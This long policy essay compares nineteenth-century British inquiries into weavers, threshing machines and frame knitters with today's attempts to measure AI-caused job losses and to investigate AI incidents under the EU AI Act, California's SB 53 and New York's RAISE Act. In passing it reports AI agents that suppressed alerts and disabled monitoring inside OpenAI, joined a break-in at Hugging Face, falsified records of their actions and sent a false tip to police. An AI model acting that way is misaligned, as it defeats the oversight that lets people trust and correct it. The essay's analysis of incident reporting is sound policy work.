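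The possible fines also give lawyers little reason to study the agents. State law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Lawyers who want a larger penalty would do better to count misleading statements. The orders Bonta is seeking could matter much more than the fines.

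OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence against the charge that the danger was foreseeable, but it raises a good question about causes. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Comparing the companies could show which training methods and safeguards went with fewer incidents, but a case against one company does not require that comparison.

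The lawsuit may also make companies less willing to publish what they find. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's reports had no legal protection comparable to that of NTSB reports.

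## Deciding whether AI caused a job loss

The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face could read what the agents had written before the agents joined it. An economist who wants to know whether AI caused someone to lose a job usually has only the employer's explanation. Many people who lose work get no explanation, because nobody dismissed them.

### Five ways to lose work

| Route | What happens | What the employer is likely to announce |
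|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | Software takes over a worker's tasks and the employer dismisses her | a layoff, perhaps with AI as the reason |
| Fewer new hires | The employer leaves posts empty when people go | nothing |
| Lower prices | Clients pay less for work that AI has made easier | nothing |
| Lost customers | Customers leave for a rival that uses AI to charge less | a layoff, with falling sales as the reason |
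| Shifted budgets | The employer cuts staff to pay for computing | a layoff, with AI or "restructuring" as the reason |

An employer's stated reason is most useful in cases of direct replacement and shifted budgets, because managers know what they decided and roughly why. Even then, the reason may be a forecast, as when a manager dismisses ten people because he expects software to do their work next year.

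A company that has lost customers may honestly give the wrong reason for cutting jobs. A design studio whose clients have gone to a cheaper rival that uses AI may know only that orders are down, so it will blame the market. An assistant commissioner in a linen district could make the same mistake when he found too many weavers but no power looms there.

### The latest counts

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports a separate count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. That count reached 214,218 by the end of November, including 20,992 that month. At the end of October, it was about 193,000, some 15,000 below Goldman's. The two counts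 are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both rely on what companies announce.

Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). But *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that announced cuts of all kinds fell 41 percent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. AI's share therefore rose from just under 5 percent to 21 percent. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 percent, so the fall doesn't show that AI is harmless.

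The monthly figures change too sharply to measure what AI can do. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. November's rise may come largely from one company. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger counts cuts when employers announce them, so the November figure may include jobs that will last several more years.

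AI has also created work, most visibly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the industry's usual trend. This estimate can't be combined with the count of 208,000 announced dismissals to give AI's net effect on jobs, because a departure from a trend is a different kind of measure. The new jobs also go to different people, so they don't help those who were dismissed, and the building work ends when the data centre is finished.

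As of June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. This is about twice the monthly average of announced layoffs, as we would expect if much of the loss came from jobs that employers never filled. Goldman's economists see the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In August they described the effect on hiring as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

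### Why the counts can be too high or too low

AI gives companies a respectable excuse for job cuts. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose products are selling badly, can appear forward-looking by saying it is reorganising around AI. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast suggest checking whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, Human Resources Director, 2026). If a company says that AI will now answer billing questions, outsiders can later ask whether it does, but they can learn very little from a promise to become more efficient.

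A less obvious error can arise when employers cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was taking "the money for those roles" whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. If an employer would have kept a worker had it not been buying computers for AI, then AI is a cause of her dismissal under the counterfactual test, even though no software is doing her job. Counting her as replaced by AI would correctly treat AI as a cause of her job loss but exaggerate what it can do.

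The counts leave out hiring freezes, teams that shrink as people leave, and people whose pay falls. They may also miss some ordinary layoffs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs showing that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer who lays people off in a recession will naturally blame the recession, even if AI is the reason no one is hired back. The 1827 committee had seen a slump and machinery combine in the same way in the cotton districts.

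The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 208,000, because nobody knows how much correcting for false excuses would lower the figure or how much correcting for lost customers would raise it.

### The payroll study of young workers

Since announcements don't cover hiring, economists have looked at who is in work. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into fifths using another team's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to AI.

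Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed group had kept pace, every 100 jobs would have become 110. Instead there were 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

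Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample, so the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap among young workers came from hiring. Young people left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Even a perfect count of layoffs would therefore not have shown most of what the study found.

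**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs could also have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth. Employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. This suggests that interest rates explain little of the decline, but the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 that mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may not show how office employers reacted in 2022.

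**Earlier over-hiring.** Employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some later decline was likely even without AI. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points undid the boom by late 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the result little. Over-hiring therefore explains the first part of the fall much better than the second.

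Education is a more serious objection, because graduates hold many of the most exposed jobs, and the pandemic may have harmed their education. After allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. In the sample that begins in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, and chance could explain the rest. But AI may harm workers mainly by doing what graduates learned from books. In that case, allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. The estimates with and without the adjustment are therefore best read as a range.

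Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Their best evidence that AI played a part is that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task, but not clearly in those where it mostly helps a person do it. They separated the two groups using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The link between this first kind of use and falling employment was weaker among older workers. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

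### Evidence of less disruption

Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work for much of the apparent effect of AI. They argue that young employees are harder to train remotely, and that many jobs people can do at home are also exposed to AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied this method as closely as they could to the payroll records, and the link remained. The two teams identified junior staff differently, one by a rating of the role and the other by age, so the conflicting results don't show which team is right. The two causes may also be connected, because firms that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

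The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is harder to reconcile with the payroll study. For young workers from 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1. The payroll sample shows a gap of 13.2 points for the same years, far outside that margin.

| Evidence | Data | Comparison | Result | Main objection |
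|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | payrolls to June 2026 | people aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19 percent shortfall | shrinks by half or more after allowing for education |
| Lambert and Schindler | online profiles and job advertisements | junior hiring, allowing for remote work | much weaker link to AI | payroll records give a different result |
| American Community Survey | national survey, 2022–24 | young workers in the most and least exposed fifths | 2.2-point gap, possibly none | stops in 2024 |

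The payroll sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole country. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that the sample's disagreement with the survey is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Part of the disagreement comes from the Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights the survey.

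Employers have probably hired fewer young people because of AI, but 19 percent is likely too high for the country as a whole. We can't use the survey to judge 2025 and 2026, when the payroll gap kept growing.

Economists could instead compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but this could give the wrong answer if the adopters take customers from their rivals. The adopters would then hire while their rivals cut staff, and AI would appear to create jobs even if total employment had fallen.

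### Asking employers for the cause

In March 2025, New York became the first state to require employers to mark a box on their mass layoff notices if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* reports that anyone who marks the box must also specify whether the technology was AI. In the first year, no business reported AI as a reason, according to the National Law Review.

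By early 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices covering nearly 28,300 workers. If employers had cited AI for the same share of job cuts as in Challenger's national figure for 2025, they would have cited it for about 1,300 of these workers. The comparison is rough, since companies that blamed AI may have cut jobs in other states or in layoffs too small to need a notice. But mentioning AI to investors may also benefit a company in a way that mentioning it to a labour department would not. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clearer guidance.

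California's law is better designed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and Giella says it takes effect in July 2027. It applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must state how many jobs it is cutting because of the technology, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is using, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). An employer using AI as an excuse would have to name tasks that its former staff could recognise.

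The law does not define "substantial part". If a call centre closes because sales have fallen and a chatbot has taken half the calls, either cause might pass the counterfactual test. One employer could report AI as a cause and another in the same position could leave it out. The law also covers only workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and generally only layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days.

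The bill's largest gap is hiring. Earlier versions would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Lawmakers removed this requirement, although the payroll study suggests that most of the effect on young workers has come through hiring. Instead, they asked the state's Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The department can choose which of four subjects to cover, and one is a summary of existing research, so it could comply without collecting new evidence.

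Since October, Connecticut has also required employers to address AI in their layoff notices, according to Giella. New York's legislature went further in June, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The governor had not signed it by late August, when supporters publicly urged her to (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

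The main federal proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to tell the Secretary of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many empty posts they had decided not to refill (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025). These reports would cover two of the five routes well, replacement and reduced hiring, if employers answered honestly.

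But the bill relies on the words "substantially due to", so it shares California's problem. PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows it still in committee, and members of the House introduced their own version in June. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists it among six federal bills introduced in the year to March 2026, including the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The same paper asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

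An employer can reliably report that it had 40 people answering billing questions last year and has 25 now. It can also report when it began using a chatbot and how many calls the chatbot handles. It can much less reliably estimate how many people it would have employed without the chatbot. Legislators could ask every large employer, including those that don't think AI has affected them, to report their staffing and AI use, and leave it to others to estimate what staffing would have been without AI.

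### A trade in which nobody loses a job

Even perfect reports from every employer would miss a freelancer whose rate falls. In an invented example, 100 freelance translators work for a few agencies, which begin producing first drafts with AI and paying the translators to correct them. Each translator can correct more words than she could translate in the same time, and lower prices bring in enough new business to keep all 100 busy.

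| Each translator's week (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per word | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Words | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Income | $1,000 | $700 |
| Software, insurance and other costs | $150 | $150 |
| Left to live on | $850 | $550 |

Her income falls by 30 percent, but what she has left after costs falls by 35 percent because those costs stay the same. A weaver was exposed in a similar way, since his pay came out of what remained after the cost of the yarn. The official and academic measures would record very little of this.

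| Measure | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Goldman's and Challenger's counts | no layoffs |
| New York and California notices | none, because the translators are not employees |
| Clarity Act reports | no layoffs and no unfilled posts |
| The payroll study | nothing, because the translators are not on a payroll |
| Number of translators in work | 100 before and 100 after |
| Words translated | up 40 percent |
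| Rate per word | down 50 percent |
| Income after costs | down 35 percent |

If lower prices had brought in no new business, the original million words a week would have kept only about 71 translators busy. The agencies would have stopped calling the other 29, again without dismissing anyone.

The fall in the rate does not prove that AI caused it, so an investigator would need a comparison group, such as translators of court documents whose clients refuse AI drafts. Suppose the court translators also earned 10 cents a word before and now earn 9. If general pressure on prices affected both groups equally, AI accounts for 4 of the 5 cents a word that the agency translators lost.

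But the court translators' rate may have fallen because agency translators had moved into court work, much as cotton weavers had crowded into linen. AI would then be responsible for all 5 cents, and for the court translators' lost cent as well. The investigator could check by asking court translators when they started court work and what they translated before.

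## Why the diagnoses failed, and where they did not

Of the five main inquiries into these trades, only the Poor Law Commission overlooked the machine entirely. The other four named the power loom or, for the knitters, the terms on which people rented frames, but made mistakes about other things.

| Inquiry and harm | What the machine did | Causes named | Remedy proposed | Later evidence | Kind of error |
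|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration Committee, 1827: weavers out of work | The power loom lowered pay first and took jobs later | power loom, slump, no room in other trades | emigration | work came back but the old pay did not | sound diagnosis, poor forecast, remedy too small |
| Weavers' committee, 1834–35: very low pay | The power loom worsened a fall that had already begun | machinery, taxes, currency, yarn exports, low profits | local minimum wages | pay fell before power looms were common | causes neither weighed nor connected |
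| Weavers' commission, 1837–41: low pay and unemployment | The power loom also drove weavers into other kinds of cloth | too many weavers, easy entry, power loom | leaving the trade | the power loom produced much of the later surplus | took an intermediate cause for the main one |
| Poor Law Commission, 1832–34: rural poverty | The threshing machine took winter work | poor relief | workhouses | unemployment rose more in winter where machines had spread | missed the machine and probably mistook an effect for a cause |
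| Muggeridge, 1844–45: knitters' low pay | Frame rent made it profitable to spread the work | easy entry, surplus knitters, frame rent | fewer knitters or more trade, better designs | frame rent survived until 1874 | good diagnosis, but a remedy that left frame rent alone |

These errors are too different to have a single explanation, but some explanations fit more of them than others.

### Economic doctrine

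Many of these officials believed that government should leave trade alone. Bastos's *Por uma economia política das comissões reais de inquérito britânicas* compares the final reports of eight royal commissions that sat between 1832 and 1850, including those on poor relief, weavers and knitters. In Bastos's reading, the commissioners cleared free markets and the factory system of blame for the misery they investigated. Bastos thinks the commissioners improvised but kept reaching similar answers because they shared assumptions, not because anyone planned it.

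The investigators' doctrine explains their remedies better than their diagnoses. The Select Committee on Emigration wanted the country to give labour-saving inventions "every protection", but still named the power loom as a cause of distress. The weavers' commissioners blamed both competition from power looms and the surplus of weavers.

Doctrine did not rule out all intervention either. The commissioners who studied factory children in 1833 wanted to keep those under nine out of most textile mills and limit the hours of those under eighteen. The commissioners on the 1840 children's inquiry wanted to stop women and girls from working underground in mines. Bastos explains that the commissioners saw society as a set of contracts between free adults. Parents hired out their children and took the wages, so the child had agreed to nothing and Parliament could step in. This reasoning did not cover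 the women in the mines, and Bastos attributes that exception to worries about morals. A commissioner who thought this way could accurately describe what a machine had done to a grown man and still see no reason for Parliament to act.

Doctrine did more damage when it made the poor responsible for correcting a cause of their poverty. In 1841 the weavers' commissioners wrote that only the weavers' own conduct could bring their numbers into line with demand. The commissioners said weavers should look for other work, keep their children away from the loom, and not start families on a wage that would support one person. This advice may have been sensible, but it made it look as if the weavers had caused the surplus of labor themselves.

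The case for blaming doctrine is strongest for the Poor Law Commission. According to the Open University, ministers in 1826 defended refusing to help starving weavers by saying relief would encourage employers to pay even less. The commissioners later made much the same argument about farmers, so they had the theory before they had any evidence from Sussex.

### Answers chosen in advance

Some inquiries started with remedies already ruled out, or with one already in mind. The committee of 1811 objected to restrictions on machinery partly because, as Hansard records, the same grounds would once have justified restricting "the introduction of the loom itself". The members could have made this argument whatever machines were doing to the weavers. Maxwell's allies, by contrast, wanted a minimum wage before their committee met, but most of the causes they then listed gave little support for one.

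The government's question could also influence the answer. It told the Poor Law commissioners to examine the poor laws, and they found the main cause of rural poverty there. Edwin Chadwick, who wrote their report with Senior, later worked on the sanitary inquiries of the 1840s. In one of these, the commissioners argued that filthy towns broke people's spirit of independence and left them relying on charity. Both explanations may be partly true, but it is suspicious that each commission blamed so much on what it had been told to examine.

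Muggeridge is the clearest exception. The government sent him to investigate truck, but he looked well beyond it. Although he had doubts about new laws, he explained how frame rent kept surplus workers in the trade.

### Who gave evidence

One-sided evidence weakened the diagnoses of both Maxwell's committee and the Poor Law Commission. But Hickson misread the weavers' trade even though the assistants on the weavers' commission had heard both masters and workers.

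An inquiry run by one side could also get the cause right. The politician Daniel O'Connell dismissed the Devon Commission, appointed in 1843 to study Irish farming, as "all landlords and no tenants". Yet Frankel reports that its members blamed bad relations between landlord and tenant, and that their report helped show how far an unjust land system had caused rural poverty. Similarly, the government set up the factory commission of 1833 to defeat a stricter limit on child labour, but the evidence the commission printed supported the workers' account of the mills.

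The factory commissioners also had a good rule for choosing witnesses. In Manchester their agents asked a workers' committee to nominate three people from each branch of industry: one who still worked there, one who had left for a better job, and one who had left because of ill health. An assistant commissioner who visited weavers in their cottages met only those who had stayed. He could learn how badly they lived, but not whether the weavers who left had done any better, which he needed to know before advising others to leave.

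### Chains cut short

Four of the inquiries had trouble with chains of causes. The weavers' committee did not connect the causes it listed. The weavers' commissioners and the Poor Law commissioners each stopped at a cause that a machine may itself have produced. Muggeridge followed the chain as far as frame rent but proposed nothing to break it at that point.

These mistakes were avoidable, because the Emigration Committee had traced such a chain in 1827. Its members noticed that many country weavers also rented a few acres at high rents, which they paid partly from their weaving, so a fall in pay for weaving threatened their farms too. The members also saw the distress spread to the poorer ratepayers, some of whom needed relief themselves because they had paid so much towards other people's relief.

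The government divided up its inquiries in a way that made such chains harder to see. Allen argues that farm labourers' families were poor largely because factory spinning had taken away the work that women used to do at home. He quotes Cobbett, who in the 1820s visited a Gloucestershire village where women had spun yarn for the blanket makers of Witney until machinery replaced them. One village is weak evidence for such a broad claim. But if Allen is right, the Poor Law commissioners missed the effects of two machines, and the second, the spinning machine, was used in an industry they had little reason to investigate.

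### Comparing places and dates

None of the inquiries systematically compared places with and without the machine. This omission mattered most for the Poor Law Commission, which could easily have made the comparison.

For the weavers, however, a simple comparison could have given the wrong answer. Muggeridge reported on both north-west England, where most of the cotton power looms were, and Irish linen, which had practically none. Allen puts the pay of Ulster's linen weavers at about a shilling a day, or 6s. for a six-day week. A weaver told the committee of 1834 that he earned 5s. 6d. Someone who compared only these two figures might have decided that power looms made almost no difference to pay. They would also have needed to find out how far pay had fallen in each place and whether cotton weavers had been moving into linen.

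Hickson went wrong by judging a changing trade from one short period. The Emigration Committee similarly mistook unemployment in a slump for permanent unemployment. But the weavers' committee heard about wages going back to 1797 and still could not rank the causes it listed. Old wage figures helped only if someone compared them with the dates when power looms spread, as Chapman eventually did.

Mistakes lasted because nobody reviewed the findings later, though this does not explain how they arose. The weavers' commission finished its work in February 1841, a year before the next big improvement in the power loom, and nobody had the job of revising its conclusions. Workers in other trades had to wait for their own inquiries. In May 1838 the knitters of Leicester asked the Home Secretary to include them in the weavers' inquiry, and according to Frankel they promised "a mass of incontestable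 evidence". Muggeridge did not start work on the knitters' inquiry until 1844.

Few commissions led to a permanent body, according to British History Online's *Introduction* (1984). The Poor Law Commission did lead to one, a central authority that ran the reformed system from 1834. Its job was to carry out the commissioners' conclusions, so it had little reason to question them.

### Did the same men bring the same conclusions?

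Senior and Muggeridge each worked on two of these inquiries, so they may have carried conclusions from one to the other. Senior certainly reused some, because he put parts of his old study of trade unions into the weavers' report. In the same report, the commissioners drew on his economic writings to argue that wages determine the price of food, not the other way round.

Muggeridge is harder to judge. The weavers' commissioners had said that pay was low because unskilled people could take up weaving too easily, and four years later he said the same about knitting. He may have gone to Leicester expecting to find the same cause. But the explanation was true of both trades, and he added an account of frame rent that he could only have got by studying the knitters.

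Other inquiries had more people in common. Collinge lists four men, including Chadwick, who worked on the Poor Law inquiry and then joined the factory commission of 1833. Chadwick helped write the final reports of both. Joseph Fletcher, the secretary of the weavers' commission, became secretary of the children's inquiry of 1840, and Collinge shows that three of the weavers' commission's assistants, including Symons, joined him there.

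If people carried their conclusions from one inquiry to the next, these inquiries should have agreed closely. Yet the factory and children's commissioners both recommended new restrictions on employers, while the weavers' commissioners told workers to help themselves. The difference mostly follows the line between children and adults, so shared beliefs explain it better than shared staff. (The test is imperfect, because assistants did not draft the final reports.)

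The commissioners could have picked up those beliefs in many places. Only six of the 44 in Bastos's eight inquiries, including Senior and Chadwick, belonged to the Political Economy Club, a debating society that Ricardo had helped to found. Most educated men could have read the same arguments without joining.

Investigators did not reliably carry good methods from one inquiry to the next either. Symons had let Scottish weavers choose their own spokesmen, but when he worked on an inquiry into education in Wales in 1847, he offered children a penny for prompt answers. Frankel describes the Welsh report as based largely on the prejudices of landlords and Anglican clergymen.

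### In defence of the inquiries

We know about many of these mistakes because the commissioners published evidence that contradicted their own conclusions. Symons's remarks on cheap labour appeared alongside Hickson's more reassuring view of the power loom. Caprettini and Voth later took their unemployment figures from the Poor Law questionnaire. Karl Marx quoted official reports at length in his attack on the factory owners, and Frankel thinks there is no better source on social life in nineteenth-century Britain.

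The commissioners were also right that the weavers' hardship had several causes. Weavers' pay began to fall when there were hardly any power looms. Silk weavers had been in great difficulty since 1824, when Parliament repealed the laws protecting their trade, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Their trade was also overcrowded, partly because cloth making had moved from eastern England to Yorkshire and weavers left behind had turned to silk. Blaming the power loom for all of this would have been a worse mistake than some of those in the table.

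We can easily judge the commissioners unfairly in hindsight, because they could not know how much faster power looms would become and had no modern statistical methods. Frankel similarly warns against judging people by ideas that nobody had yet worked out.

But this defence does not cover everything, because Hickson and the Poor Law commissioners did not need modern economics to see that the machines deserved more attention. Hickson had counts showing how quickly power looms were multiplying, and the commissioners knew that labourers had been smashing threshing machines.

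We also cannot tell from these cases how often official inquiries went wrong. Historians have concentrated on commissions about social and economic problems, although the commissions of 1815 to 1870 dealt far more with reforming the courts and the law, as British History Online points out. All the trades here were already in distress when their inquiries began. Workers had less reason to petition Parliament about a new machine that did little harm, and an official who correctly called it harmless would have attracted little interest since.

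### Where AI differs

An AI investigator can have much better records than any Victorian commissioner. OpenAI's transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, whereas the Poor Law commissioners had to ask a churchwarden why labourers had rioted two years earlier. Payroll companies can also count jobs every month.

But private companies control far more of this evidence. A weaver could tell a committee what he had earned in 1797 without asking his employer's permission, and a neighbour could say whether a farm had a threshing machine. OpenAI, however, could decide which transcripts outsiders saw. An AI investigator may therefore know that the facts exist but be unable to get them, whereas a commissioner's main difficulty was that nobody had collected them.

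AI also changes faster than the power loom did. The weavers' commission took three years and five months from appointment to final report. A commission that started when OpenAI released ChatGPT and took as long would have reported in the spring of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its description of what AI agents could do might have been badly out of date by the time it was published.

Investigators can sometimes run an AI system again with one thing changed, if the company still lets them use the model. They also need to recreate the conditions it worked in, because its behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions and software. "AI" is a much less definite cause than "the power loom", because a power loom made much the same motions in any mill. An investigator who names AI as the cause without giving the model, its instructions and the tools it could use has not identified a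 cause that anyone can test.

To find out why a young graduate cannot find work or why a translator's rate has halved, investigators would have to compare people, places and dates, much as they would to study the weavers. Rerunning a model will not explain these harms, so the old inquiries are a closer guide to job losses than to break-ins.

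## Rules for a standing AI investigator

By late 2026 the European Union had passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, as had California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws creates a body like the NTSB, whose main job is to explain why accidents happen.

### What companies have to report

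The EU's AI Act covers the widest range of harm. Article 73 applies to systems the Act classes as "high-risk", including software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or ranking emergency calls. The company that makes such a system must report any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

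Companies do not have to do this yet. They had expected to start in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, reporting will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

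California's law, SB 53, already applies. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident that they must report:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
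- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

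New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act defines frontier models and catastrophic risk as California does but gives developers much less time to report.

Two public collections of AI incidents do not depend on any law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor and has published a common framework for describing incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Both mainly gather incidents that the media have already reported, which are probably a small fraction of the total, as Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Message Incoming*.

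| Scheme | Who must report | How soon | Link to AI | Who can investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | makers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "causal link" or "reasonable likelihood" of one | the maker, then national authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "materially contribute", "causing" or "results in" | the Office of Emergency Services reviews reports |
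| New York, RAISE Act | frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "materially contribute" for catastrophic risk | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| OECD monitor | nobody | no deadline | AI led to harm directly or indirectly | nobody |
| AI Incident Database | nobody | no deadline | someone alleges that AI was involved | nobody |

The European wording suits a first report because a company does not have to prove that its system caused the harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance also counts harm that passes through a human decision, such as when a patient gets the wrong treatment because software misread a scan. New York's deadline similarly starts once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to Morrison Foerster's *New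 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Waiting for proof is riskier than filing an unnecessary report, which wastes a few hours, because evidence may disappear in the meantime.

The thresholds are a bigger problem. California said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of incident require deaths, injuries or enormous damage. The fourth, deception, comes closest to applying because some of the agents falsified records of their actions, but it also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

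Article 73 would probably have missed the break-in too, as well as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, and neither a hacking exercise nor filling in forms on random websites is on its list of high-risk uses. (Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to tell the AI Office about serious incidents.)

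### Collecting reports and finding causes

Collecting reports does not prevent accidents if nobody studies them, as the FAA found with its records of close encounters near Washington.

California could end up with a similar pile of reports. SB 53 requires a developer to report the date of an incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use, but not why the incident happened. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, but the section that gives it this job does not let it demand transcripts or interview staff. From January 2027 it will publish a yearly summary that leaves out names and combines the incidents, so readers will not be able to tell from it whether one company's safeguards work better than another's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California still has to decide how to sort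 incident reports and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious ones.

In Europe, the maker of an AI system also has to investigate an incident after reporting it, assess the risk and correct the problem. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. But the company would be investigating itself, as OpenAI did.

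The EU's AI Office has wider powers when the same company makes both a system and the general-purpose model behind it. It can inspect the company's offices, bring in outside experts, and order the company to explain its system and keep documents. An accident investigator would need most of these powers, but the AI Office has them to find out whether a company broke the AI Act. If the company offers suitable commitments, the office can make them binding and close the case without publishing an explanation of the harm.

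### Two proposals

In their proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton and colleagues ask Congress to set up a national hub where companies, researchers and the public could report incidents voluntarily and in confidence. NIST, the federal standards agency, would run it for an estimated $10–25 million a year. The hub would be modeled on a confidential aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA, so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It would also accept reports of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

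The hub's staff could follow up credible threats, but they would mainly collect and analyse reports. The hub would also depend on companies choosing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their incidents in 2026, so voluntary reporting can reveal some incidents, but it is a poor way to learn about those a company most wants to hide.

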